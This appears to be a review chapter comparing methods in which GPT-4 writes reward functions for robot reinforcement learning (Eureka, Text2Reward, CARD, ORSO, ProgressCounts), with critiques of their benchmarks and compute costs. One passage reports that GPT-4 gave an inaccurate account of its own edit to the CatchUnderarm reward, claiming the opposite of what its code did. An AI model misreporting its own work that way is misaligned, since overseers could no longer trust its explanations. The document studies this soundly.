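Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka with Language to Rewards. They wrote new templates for their tasks and, where possible, built the prewritten terms from components of the hand-designed rewards. The templates did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, but much worse on complicated ones. On Humanoid, the template reward specified a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and a heading straight at the target, and scored 0, no better than the sparse reward. Eureka was ahead even after its first iteration, when both methods had tried the same number of rewards.

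This is good evidence that free-form code suits reinforcement learning better than these templates. It is weaker evidence against Language to Rewards as Yu and colleagues built it. Their system passed its rewards to a planner, while here PPO learned from them, and all the template's terms had equal weight. The results also depend on how much effort people put into the templates, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

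### Learning speed

Ma and colleagues report better sample efficiency with Eureka's rewards than with the hand-designed, template or sparse ones. Their evidence is one set of training curves, averaged over the 20 two-handed tasks. The curves begin when an agent starts training on the finished reward, so they exclude the interactions used by up to 400 earlier training runs.

Averaging over tasks also makes the curves hard to interpret. Suppose two rewards lead to equally fast learning on ten tasks, and one also works on five tasks where the other never succeeds. The average curve for the reward that solves more tasks would be higher throughout training, although learning was no faster on any task that both could solve. Curves for individual tasks would separate learning speed from the number of tasks solved.

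The evidence is stronger for Eureka's higher final performance on the two-handed tasks. Using five training runs per reward, Ma and colleagues found the advantage in the mean, the median and a mean that excludes extreme results, all reported with 95% confidence intervals. These intervals account for random variation between the final training runs but not between searches, because each task contributes only one final reward from Eureka.

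Eureka's average curve was also less smooth than the one for hand-designed rewards. Ma and colleagues suspect this is because PPO's settings had been tuned for the hand-designed rewards.

### What each part contributes

To test whether revision helps, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 first attempts at a reward function for each task and compared the best of them with the result of two iterations of 16. Revision did better on both benchmarks. Even with 16 attempts per task, Eureka's first iteration was on average worse than the experts' hand-designed rewards, and it overtook them only in later iterations.

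Ma and colleagues conclude that evolution is indispensable to Eureka's final performance, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because it covers only the first two of five iterations. The comparison would have needed 80 first attempts to match the number of attempts in the full search.

In another test, the training summary given to GPT-4 contained only the success metric and left out the reward components. The average score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, and the drop was larger on tasks with more complicated robots. This comparison is less sensitive to lucky results than the others because it averaged over independent searches instead of taking the best one. The drop suggests that GPT-4 uses the component details, even if it sometimes misdescribes its own edits.

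Eureka performed worse with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker language model, but its rewards still matched or exceeded the hand-designed ones on most Isaac Gym tasks. Ma and colleagues left the Anymal task out of this comparison because GPT-3.5 never produced working code for it. Counting it as a failure would make the GPT-3.5 results worse.

Eureka can also start from a reward written by a person instead of GPT-4's first batch. On a selection of two-handed tasks, this did better than both the original hand-designed reward and the normal version of Eureka. The gain over the original isn't surprising, because the search looks for improvements on it, but the gain over the normal version means that the human-written code contained something useful that GPT-4 had not found by itself.

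The largest change in the published examples was on Kettle, where one hand holds a kettle, the other holds a bucket, and they have to bring the spout to the bucket. The hand-designed reward penalized the distance between each hand's fingers and its handle. It added a bonus for bringing the spout close to the bucket, but only when each hand's five finger distances summed to less than 0.7. The summary showed that the agent almost never succeeded and that the left hand's sum averaged 0.88, so the agent rarely received the bonus.

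GPT-4 kept all the variables but changed the relative sizes of the reward terms. It raised the largest possible bonus from 0.5 to 5 and compressed the two distance penalties, whose total fell from about 1.29 to 0.29 at the average distances in the summary. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%.

Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. The Kettle task fits this idea well, as do the results of Booth and colleagues, whose participants often misjudged how rewards would add up even in a tiny grid.

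Another example suggests that GPT-4's stated reasons for changing a reward may have little to do with the improvement. On CatchUnderarm, one hand throws an object to the other. The hand-designed reward was e^(−10x − 0.2θ), where x is the object's distance from its goal and θ is its rotation error. GPT-4 wrote that the rotation error had hardly changed during training, so it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance component unchanged. But its new reward, e^(−12.5x − 0.1θ), was less sensitive to rotation and more sensitive to distance. The success rate still rose from 33% to 64%.

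Ma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had simply reproduced rewards from its training data with different variable names. They computed both the generated and the hand-designed reward for every step of a training run and measured the correlation between them. The correlation was mostly weak, and lower on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative, even though the generated reward did much better than the hand-designed one. They conclude that Eureka can discover principles of reward design that run counter to human intuition.

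The low correlations are reasonable evidence against copying, but the claim about new principles needs more support. The cabinet-opening reward that scored 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30 with the hand-designed one. Its main component is e^(20p), where p is how far the drawer is open. This component is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,400 at p = 0.39, the threshold for success, while the other two never exceed 1. Because it grows so steeply, a few steps near success can determine the correlation, even if both rewards favour the same behaviour.

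A Eureka reward for ShadowHand had a correlation of −0.26 and a score of 1.45. Its orientation component can give an object turned 180 degrees away from the target the same reward as one that matches it. The benchmark's own bonus for reaching a target may have made up for this fault. Ma and colleagues added the bonus to all of Eureka's rewards on this task and a similar one, AllegroHand, because the hand-designed rewards included it too. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that people wrote part of the reward on these tasks.

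### Fairness of the comparison

Eureka tried up to 400 candidate rewards per task, while the benchmark provided one hand-designed reward. The benchmark's designers probably used some trial and error too, since the code for a two-handed block-pushing task still contains disabled lines from earlier attempts. But nobody knows whether they kept revising until changes stopped helping. Policies trained with the hand-designed reward for Kettle succeeded only 11% of the time, so at least some of these rewards were far from the best an expert could do with more time.

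Reporting the best of five searches also raises Eureka's published score. If the five final rewards differed only by chance and their scores were normally distributed, the best would still score, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Retraining five agents on the final reward removes some of the luck from the search's single runs, but a user who runs only one search should still expect a lower result than the published one.

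Eureka uses the success metric to choose between candidate rewards, and Ma and colleagues then use the same metric to evaluate the one it selects. The people who wrote the benchmark rewards may also have cared about qualities the metric does not measure, such as smooth movement.

The PPO settings favour the hand-designed rewards, but we can't tell how much this offsets the advantage of Eureka's large search. Tuning PPO separately for each type of reward would help settle this.

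A more demanding baseline would give the hand-designed reward the same 400 training runs, with a program adjusting its weights as AutoRL does. This could change the comparison, because much of GPT-4's edit to the Kettle reward changed the relative size of existing components. If tuned weights closed most of the gap, Eureka's advantage would come mainly from searching rather than from the freedom to write new code. The published experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that an automated search can find better rewards than the ones these benchmarks provide.

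### Pen spinning

Ma and colleagues also tried a task without a benchmark reward, in which a simulated five-fingered hand spins a pen. They took the existing ShadowHand environment and replaced its cube with a pen, without changing the physics. Training had two stages:

- **Turning the pen to random orientations:** Eureka generated a reward for this task, and an agent trained on it.
- **Spinning:** the same agent continued to train on the same reward, but its targets now followed a fixed sequence of orientations. Whenever the pen came close enough to one target, the environment switched to the next, and completing the whole sequence counted as one spin.

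After the second stage, the hand spun the pen many times in a row. Neither an agent that had completed only the first stage nor one trained on the spinning sequence from the start could complete a single spin.

Ma and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of rapid pen spinning on such a simulated hand, and as a task that manual reward design had not made feasible. But people decided to split the task into two stages, and they chose the order of the stages, the sequence of targets and the axes of rotation. The main axis was perpendicular to the palm, and Ma and colleagues trained further agents to spin the pen around other axes. GPT-4 only had to write a reward for turning an object to a given orientation, the same problem as in the original ShadowHand task.

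All three agents in the experiment used Eureka's reward, so the comparison shows that the two-stage training was necessary, but not that a hand-designed reward would have failed. ShadowHand already has a hand-designed reward for turning a cube, and training on it with the same two stages would have been an obvious test.

### Feedback in words

For goals that are hard to express as a success metric, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with comments from a person. GPT-4 wrote one reward at a time for the running Humanoid, and the person described what each trained agent did wrong. The first agent moved forward in squat jumps, the second waddled with its torso close to the ground, and the third hopped on one foot. The fourth reward omitted an earlier penalty for a low torso, so the person asked GPT-4 to restore it.

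Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who were not involved in the research two videos in random order, one of the agent trained with these comments and one of the agent trained on the best reward from the automatic search. Fifteen students preferred the agent trained with comments, although it ran at a speed of 5.58 and the other at 7.53. If the students had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

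Most viewers preferred a slower robot with a steadier gait to the one from the automatic search, which had selected its reward for speed alone. This shows a limit of the success metric, but the study compared only two agents on one task, so it can't show that comments generally produce better rewards.

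## Text2Reward and CARD: generated rewards against expert rewards in robot manipulation

A single Eureka search can train 80 agents before selecting a reward. One-shot generation takes much less compute because an agent trains on the first valid reward that the language model writes. With no search beforehand, the learning curve shows all the experience used to reach the result. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared one-shot rewards with expert-written ones on 17 robot manipulation tasks. A later pipeline, CARD, revises its rewards but is designed to avoid training an agent on every version.

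### How Text2Reward writes a reward

Eureka shows GPT-4 part of the environment's source code. Text2Reward instead uses a compact description, written as Python classes that list the objects in the environment and their properties. In a task with cubes, for example, the description includes the gripper's position, its openness between 0 and 1, and a function that checks whether the robot has grasped an object. Each entry has a data type and often a short comment. The experts who built the environment can write this description once and reuse it for other tasks.

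The prompt also gives GPT-4 an instruction, such as "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters", and advice on writing the reward. According to this advice, a manipulation reward usually includes the gripper's distance from the object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal state, and a penalty for large actions. Another recommendation is to divide the reward into stages with nested if-statements.

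Text2Reward runs the code that GPT-4 writes and sends any error message back to GPT-4 until the code works. Xie and colleagues checked 200 rewards written without this repair step and found errors in 13% of those from zero-shot prompts and 10% of those from few-shot prompts. Most of the faulty rewards used a variable that belonged to another class or did not exist. The repair step brought the error rate close to zero.

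A zero-shot prompt contains no example rewards. A few-shot prompt adds examples from a library of instructions paired with working rewards. Experts write the first entries, and generated rewards can be added later. Text2Reward used the one example whose instruction was most similar to the new one, and it excluded the expert reward for the task itself. The few-shot results therefore show how well GPT-4 writes rewards when the prompt includes an expert's reward for a related task.

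### Three rewards for lifting a cube

In the Lift Cube task, the robot has to pick up a cube and raise it by 0.2 m. In the table, d is the distance from the gripper to the cube and h is how far the cube has risen, both in metres.

| Component | Expert | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the cube | 1 − tanh(5d) | −0.4d | 1 − tanh(5d) |
| Holding the cube | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 |
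| Lifting | h/0.2, up to 1, only while held | −0.4 × the gap between h and 0.18 | 1 − tanh(5 × the gap between h and 0.2), only while held |
| Success | 2.25, replacing the other terms | None | 5, replacing the other terms |

Without an example (zero-shot), GPT-4 chose sensible quantities but weighted them poorly. The expert reward adds 1 per step for lifting a held cube to the target, four times the bonus for holding it, while the zero-shot reward adds about 0.07 for lifting, roughly a third of its bonus for holding. Ma and colleagues attributed the same weakness to human designers.

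The zero-shot reward also peaks at the wrong height. It measures the height of the cube's centre, which starts 2 cm above the table, so the reward is highest when the cube has been lifted 0.18 m, while success requires 0.2 m. An agent may still succeed, because lifting the cube the last 2 cm lowers the reward by only 0.006 per step.

The few-shot reward is much closer to the expert one. We can see a possible reason by comparing its numbers with those in the rewards for Pick Cube, where the robot has to carry the cube to a given point.

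| Reward | Success | Holding the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Lift Cube, expert | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Pick Cube, few-shot | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Pick Cube, expert | 5 | 1 |
| Lift Cube, few-shot | 5 | 1 |

Agents did better on Pick Cube with the few-shot reward than with the expert one. Xie and colleagues say the two rewards have a similar structure but different weights, which suggests to them that language models can tune a reward's numbers. But each few-shot reward uses the same numbers as the other task's expert reward, so GPT-4 probably copied them from the example in its prompt.

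The few-shot reward for Push Chair, where a two-armed robot pushes a swivel chair to a target, shares small details with the expert reward for the same task. Both use the same clipped logarithm of the distance to the chair, a weight of 0.2 on the chair's tilt and a weight of one millionth on the size of the action. Text2Reward had excluded this expert reward from the examples, so the details may have come from an expert reward for a similar task or from GPT-4's training data.

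### Results on 17 tasks

Xie and colleagues trained agents with PPO or SAC on seven tasks from ManiSkill2, an edition of the benchmark used to test DrS, and ten from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm performs tabletop tasks such as opening a drawer. They plotted success rates over training, averaged over five seeds. They report that generated rewards matched or beat the expert ones on 13 of the 17 tasks, in both success rate and speed of convergence. The 13 apparently include four on which the generated rewards did better. The table lists the tasks whose results they discuss individually.

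| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Handle Press (MetaWorld, zero-shot) | Faster convergence than with the expert reward |
| Drawer Open (MetaWorld, zero-shot) | Higher success rate than with the expert reward |
| Open Cabinet Door (ManiSkill2) | Faster convergence than with the expert reward; zero-shot better than few-shot |
| Pick Cube (ManiSkill2) | Higher success rate than with the expert reward; few-shot better than zero-shot |
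| Lift Cube (ManiSkill2) | Few-shot better than zero-shot |
| Turn Faucet (ManiSkill2) | Zero-shot better than few-shot |
| Push Chair (ManiSkill2) | Few-shot solved it reliably; zero-shot did not |
| Stack Cube (ManiSkill2) | Neither solved it reliably without human comments |

The MetaWorld tests used only zero-shot prompts, so the gains on Handle Press and Drawer Open did not depend on an example. On Turn Faucet, the example seems to have hurt performance. The few-shot reward gives credit for turning the handle only while the gripper holds it, as a reward for lifting a cube would. But a robot can also turn a faucet by pushing the handle from one side, and both the expert and zero-shot rewards give credit for that.

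These curves are better evidence about learning speed than Eureka's, which averaged over 20 tasks. On Handle Press and Open Cabinet Door, agents learned faster from a generated reward, without the extra training that a reward search would require. The evidence is still rough, because Xie and colleagues don't define "comparable" or report how many interactions agents needed to reach a threshold. They also don't say how many rewards GPT-4 wrote for each task in the main comparison. The five seeds show how much the training runs vary, but not how much a second reward from the same prompt would differ from the first.

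On Open Cabinet Door, the few-shot reward left out the last stage of the expert reward, in which the robot brings the door to rest. Xie and colleagues think this made the policy easier to learn, which would mean that at least part of the faster learning came from an easier objective.

The zero-shot reward for the door contains an obvious mistake. It adds 1 for every step on which the handle is still, even if the door is closed, whereas the expert reward rewards stillness only once the door is open. Agents learned to open the door anyway. As with Eureka's edits, it is hard to predict from the code how well a reward will work.

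Xie and colleagues also tested whether rewards need stages. They removed every if-statement from the expert rewards, leaving a plain sum of terms, as in Language to Rewards. The altered rewards did about as well as the zero-shot ones on Lift Cube, Pick Cube and Turn Faucet but failed on Push Chair and two cabinet tasks. The researchers conclude that harder tasks need staged rewards. But the zero-shot reward for the cabinet door is almost a plain sum, and it worked. The altered expert rewards may have failed because their terms weren't designed to work without the conditions.

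Xie and colleagues tuned PPO and SAC to perform best with the expert rewards, then kept the same settings for the generated rewards. This favours the expert rewards more clearly than in Eureka's tests, because one-shot generation has no search that could select rewards to suit the settings.

Text2Reward also produced rewards for six movements that had no expert reward for comparison, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Xie and colleagues watched 100 attempts at each movement and counted between 94 and 100 successes.

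### Comments from a person

In Stack Cube, the robot has to place one cube on another and let go. When the first reward fails on a task like this, Text2Reward can use human feedback. A person sees the learning curve and videos of the trained robot, but not the code, and describes what should change. GPT-4 then rewrites the reward, and a new agent trains on it.

In one published example, the robot stacked the cube but didn't release it. The initial reward function gave up to about 3 per step for holding the cube in place and 5 for finishing the task. After feedback that the robot should let go, GPT-4 raised these amounts to about 5 and 10, which increased the gain from letting go from 2 to 5 per step. The agent trained with the new reward succeeded some of the time.

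The person then asked for a denser reward. GPT-4 added several terms, including a bonus of 3 for releasing the cube once it sits still on the target. No agent can collect this bonus, because by then the function has already returned the reward for finishing.

With few-shot rewards, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. Zero-shot rewards improved less, which suggests that comments help most when the first reward already has the right structure. The experiment used only three generated rewards for each type of prompt, and Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves. Each round also required a complete training run.

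### CARD's check before training

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun et al., 2024) introduces CARD, which replaces the person giving feedback with a program. CARD's Coder uses GPT-4 to write and revise the reward, and keeps the whole conversation so that GPT-4 can refer to earlier versions. Its Evaluator trains agents and returns feedback on the training process and on individual attempts. CARD writes one reward at a time, while Eureka writes 16.

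The Evaluator can also reject a reward without training an agent. It keeps trajectories, which are step-by-step records of earlier attempts. A new reward function can be applied to these records after the fact, with no further use of the simulator. The check, called trajectory preference evaluation, works as follows:

1. An agent trains on the first reward, and the Evaluator stores its successful and failed attempts.
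2. The Coder revises the reward. The Evaluator computes the new reward for every step of the stored attempts and takes the average per step for each attempt.
3. The Evaluator calculates the share of successful attempts that have a higher average than the failed ones.
4. If the share exceeds a threshold, set at 0.8 in the experiments, an agent trains on the new reward. Otherwise, CARD skips the training and tells GPT-4 that successful attempts should score higher than failed ones, with details of two attempts.

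Suppose a robot has to open a drawer, and the Evaluator has stored two successes and one failure. Reward X gives 1 point for each step on which the hand touches the handle. Reward Y gives the same, plus 3 points for each step on which the drawer is open.

| Attempt | Steps | Steps touching the handle | Steps with drawer open | Average under X | Average under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, successful | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
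| B, successful | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| C, failed | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Under X, attempt A scores higher than C but B does not, so the share is 0.5 and CARD skips training. Under Y, both successes, A and B, score higher than C, so the share is 1 and an agent trains on Y.

Averaging per step prevents a failed attempt from scoring highest just because it lasted longer. But it can also hide a fault, because agents learn to maximize total reward rather than the average. The check would have approved Y, although its totals are 60 for A, 60 for B and 70 for C. If an attempt ends soon after the drawer opens, an agent trained on Y might learn to hold the handle and leave the drawer shut, much like the agent that paced up and down the corridor.

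The check also doesn't measure whether a reward speeds up learning, so a sparse reward would pass with a perfect score. And the Evaluator needs at least one successful attempt to compare with the failures, but an agent early in training may not produce one on a hard task.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the feedback with MetaWorld's Door Unlock task. After the first training run, GPT-4 added a reward for rotation and changed the weights, but performance did not change. After feedback from the check, GPT-4 removed the rotation term, changed the reward for gripping and added a large bonus for completing the task, and the success rate rose significantly. A large completion bonus makes the check easy to pass, and in this case it also helped the agent.

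### CARD's results on 12 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on six MetaWorld tasks and six ManiSkill2 tasks, with two revisions per task and five seeds. They used Text2Reward's environment descriptions and its training settings, which suited the expert rewards, and gave GPT-4 no example rewards. The paper's abstract reports that CARD did about as well as the expert rewards or better on 10 of the 12 tasks, but the results section reports that it did better on three tasks and comparably on all the others.

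The paper doesn't define "comparable", so the count depends on how someone reads the learning curves. With five seeds, a large difference can look like a tie. Suppose agents succeed 80% of the time with one reward and 60% with another, and the standard deviation between seeds is 20 percentage points for both. The shaded bands around the two curves would overlap, and two equally good rewards would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time.

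Sun and colleagues also measured the amount of text that GPT-4 processed, in units called tokens, and how often its code failed to run.

| Method | Tokens per task | Code that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | 2,311 | 6% |
| Text2Reward, without human comments | 1,724 | 48% |
| Eureka | 662,883 | 17% |
| CARD | 14,182 | 12% |

Eureka used about 47 times as many tokens as CARD, mainly because it sent 96 requests to GPT-4 while CARD sent 3. Ma and colleagues describe a Eureka search with 80 requests, one batch of 16 fewer, which would still have used about 39 times as many tokens as CARD.

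Text2Reward's 48% failure rate is far higher than the 13% that Xie and colleagues found for zero-shot prompts. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and different sets of tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Text2Reward normally repairs such errors before training, so they require extra work but don't necessarily make the final reward worse.

Sun and colleagues say that the check significantly reduces unnecessary training, but they don't report how many runs it avoided. With two revisions, it can hardly avoid more than one run per task, because the first reward always gets a training run and the last one needs a run to produce the final policy. CARD therefore trains two or three agents per task, compared with up to 80 in one Eureka search. Nearly all of this reduction comes from writing one reward at a time.

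CARD did at least about as well as Eureka on these tasks with a smaller search. But Text2Reward had come close to the expert rewards on many tasks from the same benchmarks without revision, so a large search had little room to improve. The result may not hold for tasks where first attempts usually fail.

More revisions did not reliably help either. Sun and colleagues compared one, two and three revisions on nine tasks, and two revisions were best or about as good as the best on seven. A third revision clearly improved Door Unlock and Sweep Into, where the robot sweeps a puck into a hole, but considerably hurt performance on Handle Press Side and Turn Faucet. They suspect that GPT-4 damages a reward when it keeps changing one that already works. Eureka protects against this by returning the best candidate from the whole search. The CARD experiments used a fixed number of revisions, and someone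 with a new task would have to choose that number without a comparison like this one.

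## Counting the training that the search consumes

An automated search uses training now that may shorten later training. If the search uses S interactions and the reward it finds saves D interactions in every later run, it takes S/D later runs to recover the interactions used in the search.

Ma and colleagues trained agents on 400 candidate rewards per task. If one training run takes T interactions, the search used 400T. If the reward they found lets an agent reach the same success rate in half as many interactions, each later run saves T/2, and the search breaks even after 400T ÷ (T/2), or 800 runs. Because T cancels out, the break-even point depends only on the number of agents trained and the fraction of interactions saved.

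| Search | Agents trained | Break-even if the reward saves half of each run | Break-even if it saves a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRL | 1,000 | 2,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
| Eureka, five searches | 400 | 800 runs | 4,000 runs |
| Eureka, one search | 80 | 160 runs | 800 runs |
| CARD | 3 | 6 runs | 30 runs |

The savings in this table are hypothetical, and a reward that doesn't speed up learning never makes up for the training used to find it. Hardly anybody trains an agent on the same task 800 times. A large search makes more sense if the reward also works for variations of the task, as the learned Pick-and-Place reward did for about 1,600 new objects, or if many laboratories use the same benchmark.

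The formula doesn't apply when the new reward leads to a success rate that the old one never reaches, because then there is no saving in training to measure. The search has produced better performance instead of faster learning, and someone has to judge whether that improvement justifies the training the search used.

### The designer's trial runs

Designing a reward by hand can also require training runs. Suppose a designer trains 30 agents while working out a reward, each for as long as training with the sparse reward takes. If the finished reward halves that time, 60 later runs will save as much training as the design process used.

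Suppose a team has a new task and no dense reward. A designer would need 30 trial runs. An automated search would train 80 agents and find a reward that needs half as much training as the designer's. After n further runs, the team will have used the equivalent of 30 + n full runs with the designer, or 80 + n/2 with the search. These totals are equal at n = 100. If the designer needed 80 trial runs instead, the search would use less training from the first further run. If the hand-designed reward already exists, its trials no longer affect the decision, and the search would use less training only after 160 further runs.

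The result depends heavily on the number of trial runs, which designers rarely record. Designers use the same runs to find bugs in the simulator and tune the learning algorithm, so it isn't clear how many interactions to attribute to the reward. They are more likely to remember how long the work took, like the month or more that ManiSkill's makers spent on their cabinet-door reward, but that time can't be converted into a number of interactions. Automated pipelines presumably have unreported trials as well, because somebody had to test the prompts.

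Researchers can still try to reduce the training that the search uses, even without knowing how much the designer used. The total is the number of candidate rewards multiplied by the training each one gets. ORSO reduces the training given to bad candidates, while ProgressCounts uses fewer candidates.

### ORSO: stopping bad candidates early

A designer who watches a learning curve will usually stop a run that isn't improving, but Eureka trains an agent to the end on every working candidate reward. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice between candidates as a bandit problem, which means trying each option often enough to judge it without wasting too many trials on the bad ones. Each trial in ORSO is a short stretch of training with one candidate reward.

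1. GPT-4 writes a set of candidate rewards. ORSO runs each one briefly with random actions and discards any that crash or return infinite or undefined values.
2. Each remaining candidate gets its own untrained policy.
3. A selection rule picks one candidate. Its policy trains for a hundredth of a normal training run and then gets a score on the success metric.
4. ORSO updates its estimates and picks again. A policy that has to wait keeps what it has learned and continues from there when its turn comes.
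5. When one policy has had a full run's worth of training, ORSO asks GPT-4 for a new set. Half of the new rewards are revisions of the best one so far, and GPT-4 writes the other half from scratch.

ORSO also generates a new set of rewards if every candidate falls too far behind the previous best. The rewards written from scratch protect against a poor start. Eureka builds each new batch on a single winning reward, so it can use several rounds to improve a reward that was never promising.

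The selection rule that worked best is called D³RB. It relies on regret, which here means the gap between the best possible score and the score of the policy just trained. For each candidate i, the rule keeps a number

φᵢ = dᵢ√nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of turns the candidate has had and dᵢ is an estimate of how quickly its regret builds up. The candidate with the lowest φ goes next. All candidates start with the same d, so they take equal turns at first. If a candidate's average score is too far below the best average for its current d and random noise to explain, the rule doubles its d.

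Suppose candidate A still has d = 1 while candidate B has gone up to d = 2. After 16 turns, A's φ is 1 × √16 = 4. B reaches the same value after only 4 turns, since 2 × √4 = 4. B therefore gets a quarter as many turns as A, and would get a sixteenth as many if its d doubled again, but the rule never drops a candidate completely.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule limits the training wasted on poor candidates. With high probability, any candidate's total regret is at most a constant times the square root of the number of turns the best candidate gets, up to a logarithmic factor. A consistently poor candidate adds about the same regret every turn, so this also limits how many turns it gets. If the best candidate gets four times as many turns, the limit on the poor candidate's turns only about doubles, so its share of the training shrinks.

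The proof assumes that, from the start, one candidate has a higher total score than any other after the same number of turns, and that its average score keeps rising. This excludes the case that makes early stopping risky, in which one reward leads at first and then levels off while another starts slowly and ends up higher. Zhang and colleagues use this case to explain why selection is hard. It also occurs in practice, as some of the rewards that AutoRL evolved were slow at first and peaked very late. The guarantee also covers only a fixed set of candidates, whereas the full method replaces the set and resets the policies. So the evidence for ORSO comes mainly from its experiments.

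### ORSO against hand-designed rewards and equal allocation

The experiments used six Isaac Gym tasks: balancing a pole, balancing a ball, running with a four-legged robot, running with a two-legged robot, and turning an object with each of two kinds of robot hand. Each search had a budget of 5, 10 or 15 times the interactions of one normal training run, and each set contained 4, 8 or 16 candidates. With three seeds per combination, there were 27 searches per task.

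The comparison method, which Zhang and colleagues call naive selection, fully trains an agent on each candidate reward, as Eureka does. Both methods improved with larger budgets, but ORSO did better at every budget, and its task reward was 56% higher at the largest. Averaged over the tasks, ORSO outperformed the hand-designed rewards at budgets of 10 and above. As in Eureka's tests, PPO used settings that suited the hand-designed rewards.

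The experiment shows that ORSO makes much better use of a small budget than equal allocation does. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues present the 56% as an improvement over methods like Eureka, but the experiment doesn't show that ORSO would beat a full Eureka search, which normally trains 80 agents, over five times the largest budget here.

ORSO needed the equivalent of ten training runs to overtake the hand-designed rewards, whereas training on a hand-designed reward takes one. If the designer's own trials are left out, training a single policy therefore takes much less computation with the existing reward. A search that used the equivalent of 15 runs and found a reward that halved training time would break even after 30 runs with that reward, but the paper doesn't measure how fast a new agent learns from the reward ORSO selects.

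Equal allocation has one practical advantage: its runs can proceed in parallel on different graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues estimate that ORSO on one processor reaches the level of the hand-designed rewards about as fast as equal allocation on up to eight. The estimate is approximate because they calculated it from the typical duration of one PPO update.

D³RB did best on average, but much simpler rules also beat equal allocation by a wide margin. One of them, ε-greedy, trains the current leader 90% of the time and a random candidate otherwise. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from not finishing every run rather than from the exact rule.

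The choice of selection rule mattered more with many candidates. In a test on the four-legged Ant, ORSO chose among 48 or 96 rewards with a budget of 15 normal training runs and no new sets of candidates. Splitting that budget equally among 96 candidates gives each less than a sixth of a run. D³RB reliably found a good reward, while ε-greedy and other rules that commit quickly depended on luck and on average did not overtake the hand-designed reward.

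Zhang and colleagues then checked the choices by training agents on all 96 rewards with five seeds each, which took 480 full runs. The mean scores ranged from 10.24 to below 3. D³RB's choices in different seeds included the best, fifth-best and eighth-best rewards, which had nearly the same scores. The result is strong because it compares the selected rewards with the true ranking, not only with another search method. However, it covers only one task, and at least 16 of the 96 rewards scored above 9 on it, so there were many good ones to find.

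The selected rewards contain the same kind of mistake as Eureka's. The best reward for Ant has a term that, according to GPT-4's comment in the code, should encourage the robot to run straight. But the term is −e^(−10a), where a is the deviation from the target angle, so the penalty is largest when the robot is perfectly aligned. The penalty never exceeds 1, while the term for keeping the body at the right height can add 5, which is probably why the mistake did little harm. The best reward for the two-legged Humanoid has only one term, e^(10v) − 1, where v is the speed towards the target. The hand-designed reward also has terms for posture, heading and effort.

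### ProgressCounts: four candidates per task

Many candidate rewards fail because their terms have the wrong relative size, as in Eureka's edits and in GPT-4's first attempt at the Lift Cube reward. ProgressCounts, the method in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by asking GPT-4 Turbo only for a function that measures the agent's progress, not for a reward.

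For each stage of the task, with at most two stages, the function returns one number and whether that number should rise or fall. For SwingCup, in which two robot hands turn a cup with two handles, it returns the average distance from the hands to the handles and the cup's rotation error, both of which should fall.

A fixed procedure then divides each number into bins, 20 for the first stage and 1,000 for the last, so that the agent explores most finely near the goal. During training, a counter records how often agents have visited each bin. Entering a bin earns a bonus proportional to 1/√c, where c is its count. A bin with 4 visits pays half as much as a new one, and a bin with 100 visits pays a tenth. The agent also gets the sparse task reward:

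total reward = sparse reward + λ/√c

where λ sets the size of the bonus.

The bonus rewards novelty rather than progress itself. At first, almost all visits fall into bins where the hands are far from the cup, so the bonus there soon becomes very small. The agent can get a larger bonus by reaching rarely visited bins, which tend to be closer to the goal. If the bins are a little too wide or too narrow, the agent still has an incentive to move on, whereas a badly weighted reward can make it stop halfway.

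The test used the same 20 two-handed tasks as Eureka's evaluation. For each task, GPT-4 Turbo wrote four progress functions, an agent trained on each for 100 million interactions, and the best function went on to the final test with five seeds. The search therefore used 400 million interactions per task, compared with 8 billion for a Eureka search with 80 candidates.

| Task | ProgressCounts | Eureka |
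|---|---|---|
| BottleCap: taking the cap off a bottle | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| GraspAndPlace: putting an object into a bucket | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| SwingCup: turning a two-handled cup | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| LiftUnderarm: lifting a pot by its handles | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| ReOrientation: turning two objects at once | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Average success rate over all 20 tasks | 0.59 | 0.56 |

ProgressCounts did better than Eureka on nine tasks, equally well on four and worse on seven. Its higher average comes from the first three tasks in the table. On the other 17, Eureka averages 0.57 and ProgressCounts 0.53. The two methods are thus about equally good overall, but they do well on different tasks. ProgressCounts matched or beat the hand-designed rewards on 17 of the 20 tasks.

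Getting the same average from a twentieth of the candidates is a large saving, though it isn't all due to the method. Sarukkai and colleagues took Eureka's scores from its paper, which used an earlier version of GPT-4. But if these scores are the best of five searches, as Ma and colleagues describe, Eureka used 400 candidates per task and the saving is more than twentyfold.

A search that uses fewer interactions also leaves more for training. In TwoCatchUnderarm, two hands must throw two objects to each other at the same time, and no method had made progress within the usual number of interactions. Sarukkai and colleagues trained agents on four progress functions for 2 billion interactions each, for a total of 8 billion, the same as one Eureka search. The best agent succeeded 55% of the time and was still improving, while the hand-designed reward produced no successes in 2 billion interactions.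 For this task, a few long runs worked better than many short ones, and a search that trains every candidate for the same fixed length could not have shown this.

### What ProgressCounts needs besides the language model

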